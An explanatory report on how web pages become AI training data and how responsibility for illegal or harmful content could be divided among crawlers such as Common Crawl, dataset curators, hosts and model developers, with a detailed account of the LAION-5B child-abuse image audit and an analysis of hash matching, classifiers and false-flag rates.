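# Due diligence for AI training data: dividing responsibility among crawlers, dataset curators and model developers

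## How web pages become training data, and who handles them

Training data is the text, images and other material that an AI model learns from. A language model learns by predicting the next word across trillions of words, and an image generator learns from enormous numbers of captioned pictures. Nobody produces that much material specifically for training, so most of it comes from the public web, usually through several organisations. Some of it is illegal to hold, and some is lawful but causes harm when a model reproduces it. Due diligence for training data would give these organisations a continuing duty to look for such material, act on what they find and account for what they did. In some countries, mining companies and clothing brands already have similar duties for their supply chains. There is no settled way to divide this duty among the organisations that handle AI training data,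 largely because of how they share the work.

Four kinds of organisation handle web pages as they become training data. A crawler visits pages automatically and stores copies of them ("crawler" also means the program that does this). A dataset curator selects and filters a collection from those copies and publishes it. A host stores and distributes datasets or models that others have made, and a model developer trains a model on the data. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) divide the process into eight stages, from the making of creative works to the adjustments developers make after release. They caution that the stages do not form a simple cascade, because each feeds back into the others and one company may well do several jobs at once.

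### One article and one photograph

Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article with a photograph. A reader sees them together, but the newspaper's server stores them as two files. The article is an HTML file that contains the text and, where the photograph should appear, only the photograph's web address and perhaps a short description.

The first organisation to visit a web page may well be Common Crawl, a Californian nonprofit with about 18 staff. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers and small companies the kind of web copy that only large search engines had. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, free of charge. Common Crawl counts 2.2 billion pages in the November 2026 crawl, a small sample of the pages it could visit, which Common Crawl (2025) puts at over a trillion. Its program, CCBot, prioritises sites with high harmonic centrality, meaning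 those few links away from the rest of the web, and takes more pages from them. A newspaper that many other sites link to will probably be in the crawl, but not every one of its articles will be.

Before fetching anything, CCBot checks the site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner states which crawlers may visit which pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes that robots.txt has no legal force of its own, although the big search engines respect it. If the newspaper has not blocked CCBot, the crawler downloads the HTML and stores it with the server's full response. Common Crawl then derives two smaller files from the raw pages, one of metadata and links and one of plain text. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) gives the compressed sizes as 84.78 tebibytes of raw pages, 13.92 of metadata and 5.84 of text. *A Critical Analysis of the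 Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation based on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, found that images and PDFs rarely enter the archive. Common Crawl therefore has the full article but only the address and caption of the photograph, which stays on the newspaper's site.

Next a dataset curator downloads the crawl and discards most of it. Baack describes the usual steps: keep one language, drop pages that contain certain keywords, remove duplicates, and run a classifier (a model that estimates whether an item belongs to a category) trained to recognise "high-quality" text. EleutherAI, a research group, built its dataset Pile-CC with a classifier that favoured pages resembling those that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. It then set the threshold to get a dataset of the size it needed. For its C4 dataset, Google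 dropped every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. These filters mostly sort good prose from bad, and a well-written page of stolen medical records could pass all of them. The curator keeps a full copy of the pages that remain. According to Baack, the makers of the popular filtered versions did not revise their filters when critics found faults in them after publication, because they were working towards their own models.

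The finished dataset then goes to a host. Amazon stores Common Crawl's own archive for free. Hugging Face, a company that runs a public online library of datasets and models, distributes many of the collections that curators derive from that archive. PPC Land (2025), a trade news site for marketers, counts more than 50 of these collections, with tens of millions of downloads. A host can scan the files that curators upload and delete its own copy, but it cannot recall copies that others have taken. It learns how a curator chose the data only if the curator wrote that down.

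Finally, the model developer downloads the dataset, often filters it again, mixes it with chosen sources such as Wikipedia and books, and trains a model on the result. Training adjusts the numbers that make up the model. It does not store the article as a file, although models can memorise passages and repeat them. The dependable way to undo one item's influence is to train again without it. The developer then passes on the model or sells access to it. Common Crawl cites Mozilla's finding that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

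### Link datasets

The photograph reaches the developer differently. A curator of image data searches the crawled HTML for image addresses that come with descriptions and publishes the pairs as a list. LAION, a nonprofit based in Germany, built LAION-400M from Common Crawl this way, and later the far larger LAION-5B. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face offered LAION-5B for download. The curator may fetch each picture briefly to score how well the description fits, but it publishes only a table of text. Anyone who wants to train on the pictures runs a program that visits each address and downloads whatever is there.

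The curator of a link dataset distributes no pictures and the host stores none, so each developer copies them directly from the newspaper's server. This is presumably much of the technique's appeal, since a list of addresses takes up little space and avoids republishing other people's photographs. But whoever controls an address can replace the picture after the curator has checked it, so a developer may download an image the curator never saw, and two developers with the same list may train on different images. One benefit to the public is that if the newspaper takes its photograph down, later users of the list can't download it, whereas the text of the article stays in every archive and dataset that already has it.

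Only someone who has the file can check it by hash matching, which compares the file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

| | The article | The photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler (here Common Crawl) | Full copy, with address and date | Address and caption |
| Dataset curator | Full copy, if it passes the filters | At most a temporary copy; publishes address and caption |
| Host | Full copy | Address and caption |
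| Model developer | Full copy, then a trained model | Full copy from the original site, then a trained model |

### What Common Crawl leaves to others

Common Crawl chooses not to filter the pages it collects. Its director told Baack in 2023 that staff might remove pages a user needed, such as hate speech that someone wanted to measure in a particular country. The director said sorting belongs "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". Spam is the exception, because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler, and staff step in by hand to get it out. In late 2025 Common Crawl also added labels from IBM for quality and subject (including medicine, education and technology), which users can filter by.

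This is a reasonable defence of a research archive. It is somewhat weaker if language model builders are now the main users, as Baack found, and it does not cover material that even researchers may not lawfully possess. Common Crawl is less exposed to that second problem because it seldom stores pictures.

Removal requests have strained the policy most. Publishers objecting on copyright grounds have sent most of the requests that have become public. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta (2025), explained that staff cannot edit the archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, they leave the affected addresses out of later crawls and block access to them through the public search tools. Since September 2025, Common Crawl has also published a registry of everyone who has sent it a legal opt-out request, so that users of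 the data know of the objections.

Skrenta was replying to an investigation by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*. According to PPC Land, Reisner found that no content file in the archive appeared to have changed since 2016, although Common Crawl's attorney had told a Danish rights group in December 2024 that about 50% of its members' content was gone. The public search tool returned "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains whose pages were still in the archive. Skrenta denies that anyone lied and says nobody called the removals complete. He and Reisner agree that the old pages are still in the files. The 50% figure is hard to reconcile with that, and Skrenta did not tell Reisner where it came from.

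Cost is a likelier obstacle to removal than technical impossibility, although Skrenta's wording suggests that removal is impossible. The terms of use, which PPC Land (2026) quotes from a letter by the publishers' association News/Media Alliance, give Common Crawl the right to remove any crawled content at any time. According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), lawyers for a second trade body, Digital Content Next, wrote in June 2026 that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed it was complying and later pleaded the cost of overcoming technical problems. Both letters come from Common Crawl's adversaries. Still, an archive can issue a new file without the page and rebuild its index. Doing so across petabytes with 18 staff would be much harder, and it would not affect the copies that curators have already made.

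Skrenta told Reisner that policing the data's use was not Common Crawl's job, saying, "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." The organisation does a little more than store data, though. Reisner reported that it also hosts training datasets derived from its crawls, one of them for the chipmaker Nvidia, and that its developers have co-written papers on how to curate such data.

### Companies that crawl for themselves

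Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Each can see the raw pages, the filter and the finished model, so it has no supplier to blame for what it gathered itself. Anyone can search Common Crawl's archive for bad pages, and researchers have done so, but in-house archives are private. Baack noted that, for competitive reasons, leading developers had largely stopped describing their training data. Much of what the public knows about Meta's crawling comes from a leaked list of about 6 million websites.

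Site owners can refuse each crawler by name in a robots.txt file. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), using Cloudflare data, found that 21.5% of 4,468 robots.txt files barred OpenAI's GPTBot on November 30, 2026. But a refusal applies only to the crawler it names. In April 2024, when Longpre and colleagues examined the largest sites in C4, those that fully barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the text, while those that barred Common Crawl held 13.3%. Sites with at least an eighth of the text therefore barred OpenAI but not Common Crawl, from which OpenAI or anyone else could get the same pages. Many sites have since barred Common Crawl too, and by late 2025 its crawler, CCBot, was the one that the top 1,000 sites blocked most widely.

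Commercial middlemen make it harder to tell who handles scraped pages. *The New York Times* and several regional newspapers accuse Brave, which makes a web browser and search engine, of selling scraped news to AI developers, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*.

### The kinds of content at issue

The term "harmful data" covers at least five kinds of data, which differ in how much a person or program can tell from the item alone.

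Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess or share in most countries, whatever the purpose, so even someone checking for it runs a legal risk. People can often identify it from the image alone. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two American nonprofits, define AI-generated CSAM to include both wholly synthetic images and real pictures with generated elements added.

Curators cannot identify intimate images shared without consent from the picture alone, because it does not show whether the adult in it agreed to the sharing. They need a complaint, or a list that victims have contributed to. Personal data is more widespread, with names appearing across much of the web. Whether a crawler may keep them depends on the country, the purpose and sometimes who the person is. Curators of text remove some personal data automatically, such as street addresses.

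The content of pirated works is usually harmless, but the source of the copy is a problem. A novel from a pirate site can be identical to one from a licensed seller, so only provenance, the record of an item's origin and handling, distinguishes them. News articles are a related but disputed case. Many newspapers' servers send the full text before the browser runs the code that checks for a subscription, and CCBot never runs that code. Reisner describes this as getting round the paywall, while Skrenta says that CCBot does not go behind paywalls at all.

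The fifth kind is lawful but harmful material, such as racist abuse, pornography and bad medical advice. The curator must decide what to remove without a statute as a guide, and may remove too much or too little. Filtering C4 with a list of obscenities also removed innocuous writing by and about gay and transgender people. Such wrongly flagged items are called false positives.

For most of these kinds, the checker needs context, which tends to be gradually lost along the chain. The crawler has the address and the date, while a developer with a folder of downloaded text may have neither.

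### Looking beforehand and answering afterwards

Due diligence is a legal duty to look for harm and act on it before anyone complains, while liability means being legally responsible for harm once it has happened. A rule can impose either without the other. For example, an inspector can fine a restaurant owner for a filthy fridge although nobody has fallen ill, and in many places a diner who does fall ill can sue even if the fridge was spotless. The two are still connected, because a court may treat careful checks as a defence, or their absence as negligence.

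According to the News/Media Alliance's letter, Common Crawl's terms require anyone who uses the archive to develop AI to indemnify Common Crawl, that is, to cover its losses if a third party brings a claim, including one over copyright. The clause settles who pays for such claims, but it does not oblige the crawler, the curator or the developer to check any of the pages. The Alliance reads it as a tacit admission that such use is unlawful, which seems a stretch, because organisations also ask for indemnities against claims they expect to win.

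## The abuse images found in LAION-5B, and what followed

LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images, is the best-documented case of illegal images getting from the open web into a trained model. David Thiel audited the list in the autumn of 2023 as chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute that studies the harms of technology. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), he reported that the links led to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Developers had already used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run. LAION, the developers and the hosts had all had some chance to notice the images earlier, though some had a much better chance than others.

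### How LAION built and filtered the list

LAION's volunteers took the addresses of some 50 billion images from Common Crawl's metadata files, along with each image's alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), about 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the pictures, and CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scored how well each one matched its text. LAION discarded the poor matches, which were about 90% of the pairs, and published the remaining addresses and texts with various scores. It did not keep the pictures.

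LAION briefly had the files and could have compared each with the lists of known CSAM that child-protection organisations maintain. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that working with such an organisation would have let LAION filter out every known image during the crawl.

LAION relied on its own filter instead, which Schuhmann (2021) had described in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* for an earlier, smaller dataset. The filter used CLIP to compare each picture with a list of words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". If either of the two closest words was sexual, the filter searched the caption for terms related to children or teenagers, then compared the picture itself with such terms, and dropped the picture if either check found a match. Pictures that the first test did not flag as sexual apparently never went through the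 checks for children.

The first test of the filter was weak. LAION's staff labelled 3,456 samples by hand and found 12 sexual pictures. The filter had tagged four of them. Schuhmann conceded that LAION could improve the tagging, but didn't think this was a problem because sexual pictures made up less than 1% of the total. If the whole dataset matched the sample, the filter would have missed roughly a million sexual pictures.

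For LAION-5B the team trained a better classifier for sexual content, but again used CLIP to look for illegal images. It left lawful pornography in the list so that researchers could study it, and gave each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Schuhmann and colleagues advised against putting any model trained on the unmodified list into production, calling this "neither safe nor responsible", but they chose a licence, CC-BY-4.0, that allows commercial use. They also named Stable Diffusion among the projects that had already trained on subsets of the list, and thanked Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for helping to fund the work. It is hard to believe that anyone at LAION expected only academics to use the list.

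Outside reviewers did not stop the release either. The University of Washington's human-subjects office said the work needed no ethics review because the data was public. Ethics reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, found no serious issues.

### Warnings before the audit

LAION's leaders knew of the risk by 2021, when a researcher asked on its public chat server how it dealt with illegal images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), lead engineer Richard Vencu guessed that distributing a link to such an image could itself be illegal. He added that LAION had tried to remove such images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

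In October 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published *Multimodal datasets*, a critical audit of the earlier dataset, LAION-400M, and asked for a more restrictive licence that would limit its use outside research. LAION improved the tagging in LAION-5B but kept the open licence. Google, which had trained its first Imagen model partly on LAION-400M, also checked the data. Its developers found pornography and racist slurs and judged the data unfit for public use, and Google told 404 Media that it never released that model.

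In August 2022 someone reported an entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset's list of links, because the caption suggested paedophilia. Seven months later, in March 2023, a LAION engineer replied that the link was dead and that LAION had removed it anyway.

That same month, LAION computed an exact hash for every image to guard against attackers swapping the pictures behind old addresses. The hashes also gave it a way to check the whole dataset for abuse images without opening any pictures, and LAION (2024) later used them for this. In March 2023 it lacked only a list of hashes of known abuse images to compare them with, and its dated account of the clean-up records no such list before February 2024.

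### How Thiel searched without looking at the images

Thiel began investigating in September 2023 after a tip from another AI researcher, Alex Champandard, who had seen a suspicious Spanish caption. None of the entries Champandard supplied matched known abuse images, but they led Thiel to ask how to search the list properly.

The difficulty was partly legal. In the United States it is a crime to search for CSAM or view it, even for research, so people in the field had traded anecdotes about LAION-5B that none of them could lawfully confirm. Thiel therefore needed tools that examine a picture without showing it to anyone, and an organisation abroad whose staff may look. Hendrix's interview gives the steps:

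1. Thiel took the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be sexual, and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service fetches a picture and compares its perceptual hash, a fingerprint that tolerates small changes, with those of known abuse images. Stanford did not have to download anything.
2. Thiel sent the matching addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that may lawfully view such material. Its staff confirmed the abuse images and threw out mistakes, which would have misled the next step.
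3. LAION had published CLIP's numerical summary of each picture. Thiel used these to find the entries most similar to each confirmed image, and submitted them to PhotoDNA too.
4. Thiel ran pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise through a classifier from Thorn, built to spot abuse images nobody has catalogued yet. C3P reviewed the highest-scoring ones.
5. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives American reports of CSAM, supplied exact hashes, and Thiel compared them with the hashes in the dataset's metadata. An exact hash fails if anyone has altered the file at all, but it works even when the link is dead.

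MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the results of the third step for one segment of the list. The 27 matches there led to 2,773 similar entries, of which 1,954 were still online. Among these, PhotoDNA recognised 88 more matches, showing 43 different images.

Thiel reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008 when the report came out. Even the larger figure is probably too low. PhotoDNA accepted only about five addresses a second, so checking the whole list would have taken some 37 years, and Thiel searched only where abuse images seemed most likely. About 30% of the links checked were already dead, but a developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 may well have received the images that used to be there. Hash lists also contain only images that someone has already found. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number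 might be two to five times what the audit had detected.

### LAION's withdrawal and re-release

LAION took down its datasets on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) noted that European privacy law also required the immediate deletion of such images.

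LAION later complained that it had learned of the audit from Bloomberg only one day ahead, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION beforehand. The complaint seems fair, since security researchers normally warn the owner first and people could go on downloading the list all autumn. In Stanford's defence, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P so that the pictures themselves would come down. The last person to report an entry to LAION's host had also waited seven months.

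Deleting the bad links and publishing the rest of the list would have let anyone compare the two versions and obtain a directory of abuse images. Thiel had initially hoped to clean the datasets but came to think that hosts should stop offering them, except perhaps for research.

LAION avoided this problem by deleting far more than it had to. In August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its hashes with lists from three suppliers, including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online.

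| Supplier of the list | Image hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel, at Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links based on these lists, which overlapped. It also removed about 65 million other entries that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious words in the caption. The illegal links are therefore a tiny part of the difference between the versions, and people with an old copy can delete everything in that difference without learning which links were illegal.

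LAION was already working with the IWF when the discovery became public. Had it compared its exact hashes with the IWF's list alone, it would have missed over 99% of the links it eventually removed, but it could still have said truthfully that it had screened the data with a respected child-protection body. A duty to "use hash matching" would achieve almost nothing if it let the curator pick any one list and method.

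LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" for links to suspected CSAM known to its partners, and says this figure refutes claims of many thousands. The bound applies only to files that LAION's partners had catalogued by July 2024, in exactly the form they had hashed. Altered copies and images nobody had yet reported could add to the total, so the figure does not refute Thiel's guess.

During the clean-up, the campaign group Human Rights Watch sent 399 links to LAION. The linked pictures showed nothing illegal but might reveal private information about children. LAION says it could confirm private information behind only some of the links, but it removed every link it could match in the dataset. Hash lists would not have caught these photographs, because those lists cover only abuse images.

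Users must now state their affiliation to get Re-LAION-5B. LAION still advises against using it in industry, though the Apache 2.0 licence permits this. Researchers have also used the dataset. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, builds a dataset of rewritten captions from it.

### The developers and hosts of Stable Diffusion 1.5

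Developers who trained on LAION-5B had LAION's scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. Thiel told Hendrix that the first Stable Diffusion models used a broad cross-section of the list, including entries scored as unsafe, and that most of the CSAM the audit found had an unsafe probability above 90%. LAION later found that nearly all its matches scored above 99%, and that removing everything scored above 45% would remove only about 3% of the list. The developers could therefore have avoided most of the known abuse images by setting one threshold, without a hash list or anyone's permission.

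Stability AI told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version at issue. Stability AI said it had trained its own models on a filtered subset and then adjusted them further. Because the two companies had been partners on Stable Diffusion, this response clarifies who published version 1.5 more than who should have checked its training data.

It is uncertain how much the abuse images affected the finished model. In his report, Thiel accepts that a model can combine what it has learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. He does not say that the CSAM changed the model's output drastically, but he argues that repeated copies of the same picture reinforce the likeness of particular victims. Thiel also knew of at least five recent cases in which people seemed to have used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images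 of schoolchildren.

For that reason Thiel thought most of the harm lay in the models, and recommended that hosts stop distributing those based on version 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures. Thousands of these models probably existed, many of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Nine days after the report, Thiel had not heard of a single removal. Runway withdrew version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), more than eight months after Thiel's report. In November 2024 Partnership on AI (2024) published a case study by Thorn, which found that models based on version 1.5 and further trained on adult pornography were still the most popular means of generating CSAM in offenders' communities on the dark web.

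Hugging Face was the least able to see the images, because it stored only a table of web addresses. It told 404 Media that it scans what users upload, and that lists of links to other sites pose "additional challenges". That is a reasonable point about scanning, but it doesn't excuse the slow answer to the August 2022 report, since someone only had to read a caption. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, had written that people had spent much time looking for CSAM and found none. According to PBS, Thiel asked Hugging Face in his report for better ways to report and remove bad links, and Civitai did not respond to requests for comment.

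Developers seem to have learned from the affair to say less about their training data. The documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, mentions only "a wide variety of data", some of it synthetic and some filtered from public sources. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may explain such vagueness. Thiel suspects that other companies' training data has the same problem to varying degrees, but he could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. A developer that says nothing about its data is much less likely to face a similar audit.

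### Copies already taken

LAION could withdraw its own files, but not the copies other people had made. The links in those copies stop working once the host website deletes the picture, but the confirmed images were still online in December 2023, over a year after LAION had assembled the list. Some were on large services such as Reddit and WordPress. According to Thiel, they remained there because these sites check pictures on upload, and so miss any that were posted before the checks began or before the picture was added to a hash list. Deleting a picture from a website also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded or change models already trained on it.

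In an undated Hugging Face discussion titled *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, mattmdjaga asked LAION whether it had cleaned a dataset derived from another dataset. A LAION member replied that, as far as they knew, the dataset had been filtered for sexual content, but that LAION did not have all of NCMEC's hashes.

Withdrawing older datasets did not stop their circulation either. The makers of DukeMTMC shared footage from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus without the consent of the people filmed. They took the dataset down on June 2, 2019, after press reports, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that researchers could still download it and publish with it the following year. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrities' faces, also stayed available on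 Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site.

In 2021 Peng, Mathur and Narayanan traced DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and a third dataset, Tiny Images. According to the summary in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were still widely available through file sharing and in derived datasets, and researchers had used the withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in the months after retraction. Derived datasets also tend to lose the original's warnings, as the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* points out, so a later user may not know that the original was withdrawn.

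Use of a withdrawn dataset may at least decline with time. An earlier search found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four in December 2022. The later search switched to Google after GitHub's own search tool found none, so its method may explain part of the drop.

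The NudeNet dataset went unexamined for longer than LAION-5B, and it gave users the images themselves rather than links. It contains over 700,000 images for training nudity detectors and had been available on Academic Torrents since June 2019. When the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) checked it in 2025, it found nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* says that over 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P also found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Academic Torrents no longer offers the images C3P identified, but a removal notice to one website does not delete the copies people downloaded over six years.

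CommonPool, an even larger dataset of image links, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because its curators also drew on Common Crawl. They released 12.8 billion links in April 2023, after filtering out images that their software flagged as sexual. Fortune (2023) noted that Thiel's team had scanned only LAION's data, and LAION's clean-up covered only its own datasets, so neither would have removed a shared link from CommonPool.

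The curators of CommonPool tried to protect privacy, but Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the dataset's face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million faces. Users can also switch the blurring off. The dataset contained pictures of passport and credit card numbers and, by the team's estimate, at least 136,000 images of résumés. By 2025 users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

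The curators of both datasets offered ways for people to have their data removed, but people must first discover that they are in a dataset. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own leaked medical records through LAION-5B. One of LAION's authors told this person that the website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". LAION could have deleted the link from its own list that day, whatever the website did.

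## How illegal and harmful content is detected, and what screening misses

Curators and developers screen images by machine because there are billions of them, too many to check by hand, and most people cannot lawfully view abuse images. They can compare files with lists of known illegal files, run a classifier that estimates whether an unfamiliar image is illegal, or exclude whole websites before collecting anything. Each method needs different information, so the methods an organisation can use depend partly on its place in the supply chain.

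### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from every byte of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never share one. The program looks for the hash in a list, and a match is almost certainly correct if whoever compiled the list judged the original picture correctly. But cropping the picture slightly or compressing it again changes the hash completely, so the lookup finds nothing. Websites resize and recompress pictures all the time, so exact hashes miss many copies of images that have been on the lists for years.

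A perceptual hash records roughly how a picture looks. A typical method shrinks the picture, discards the colour and notes where it gets lighter or darker, so a resized copy produces nearly the same string. The program then measures how far this string is from each one on the list, and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold chosen by whoever runs it. A strict threshold misses edited copies, while a loose one also matches innocent pictures with a similar layout. A perceptual match is therefore an estimate, although people often talk about all "hash matches" as if they were identifications.

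Neither kind of hash can detect an image that nobody has reported and catalogued. The lists also differ considerably, as LAION found when it compared its dataset with three of them.

Access to the hash lists is restricted, presumably because an offender could use them to check which files would be detected. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out who may do what, mainly under American law. AI developers and the companies that host AI tools can get hashes from hotlines such as NCMEC, the American reporting centre, but with narrow exceptions they may not hold the images or train on them. Hotlines and the police may do both. The general public may not even have the hashes. It isn't clear which of these rules apply to a volunteer group that publishes datasets, though LAION did eventually obtain lists. Small companies have had an easier route since the IWF began offering them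 a hash-matching tool, *Image Intercept*.

### Classifiers

A curator or developer needs a classifier to find abuse images that are not on any list. The classifier gives each image a score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging it. Building a classifier requires real examples, which developers can generally get only by working with a hotline or the police. Few organisations have built one, and those that have published very little about how well their classifiers work.

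On November 16, 2026, OpenAI published a model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model and where the model fails (OpenAI, 2026). The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on material from past cases.

The card's most troubling figures are its detection rates by race, which *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) discusses. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed nearly 39% of the images tagged as Black and between 10% and 16% of the rest. If the test images resemble those in circulation, the signal is two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of a Black child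 as abuse of a child from another group.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for showing the gap and want it to investigate the causes. They note that other developers publish no such cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably behave differently. It would be perverse if OpenAI lost users over this gap to developers that had never measured it.

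Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. It also reports that the new classifier's flags were about twice as likely to be correct. This follows from the first figure, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% of the flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be correct. Neither figure measures how often the existing tool's flags were correct.

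Three companies that tried the classifier early reported their results. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously uncatalogued abuse images. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. SafetyKit's figure measures how much of this material the classifier finds, while the other two measure how often its flags are confirmed or lead to a ban. Those two rates would not apply to a web crawl, where abuse images may be far rarer than among the pictures those companies checked.

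OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free software, Coop, can be used for both, but organisations must provide their own reviewers, which a few volunteers assembling a dataset may be unable to do.

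### Excluding whole websites

Developers can also use lists of allowed or disallowed websites to avoid those that host abuse images, as Kale and colleagues mention. This requires checking only the web address, so nobody has to download the image. A crawler can apply such a list before it fetches a page, and the curator of a link dataset can apply it to the links. Common Crawl cannot check the hashes of photographs it doesn't store, but it could easily exclude every page from a listed site. The method also suits pirated books, because only their source shows that they are pirated.

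A list of disallowed sites misses illegal and harmful content on every other site. Thiel found that some of the confirmed images in LAION-5B were on Reddit and WordPress, and a curator who excluded those two would lose an enormous amount of lawful material. A list of allowed sites is safer, but it limits the dataset to sites that someone has had time to vet, and even a vetted site may accept uploads. Kale and colleagues give no figures for how much abuse material either kind of list keeps out. A list of abuse sites is also dangerous because an offender could use it as a directory.

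### Why most flags can be false

A tool that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if what it looks for is rare enough. Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of all items that are illegal. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of illegal items that the tool flags, and f the false-positive rate, the share of lawful items that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then

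πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The top line counts the illegal items that the tool flags, and the bottom line counts everything that it flags.

Thiel's audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images among 5.85 billion links, a rough prevalence of 0.55 per million. Suppose a tool catches 90% of illegal pictures and wrongly flags one lawful picture in a million. Per million pictures, that is 0.495 correct flags and about one false flag. The share of flags that are correct is therefore 0.495 / (0.495 + 1), or 0.33, so about two in three are false. In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, the tool would correctly flag about 2,900 pictures, miss about 320 and wrongly flag about 5,850.

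One in a million is a demanding standard. The table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate when the dataset, prevalence and sensitivity stay the same.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,850,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 58,500 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5,850 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 million | 585 | 83% |

Thiel guessed that the true number of abuse images could be up to five times what the audit detected. At five times, with a false-positive rate of one in a million, 71% of the flags would be correct, which is better but still leaves 29% wrong.

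A curator can reduce false flags by searching where illegal images are most likely to be, as Thiel did. If the curator checked only the 3% of entries that LAION had scored as most likely to be unsafe, where nearly all the matches were, the same tool would raise about 175 false flags instead of 5,850, and 94% of its flags would be correct. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the tool makes no more mistakes among sexual pictures than among landscapes, and a classifier almost certainly makes more. Illegal pictures outside the 3% would also go unchecked.

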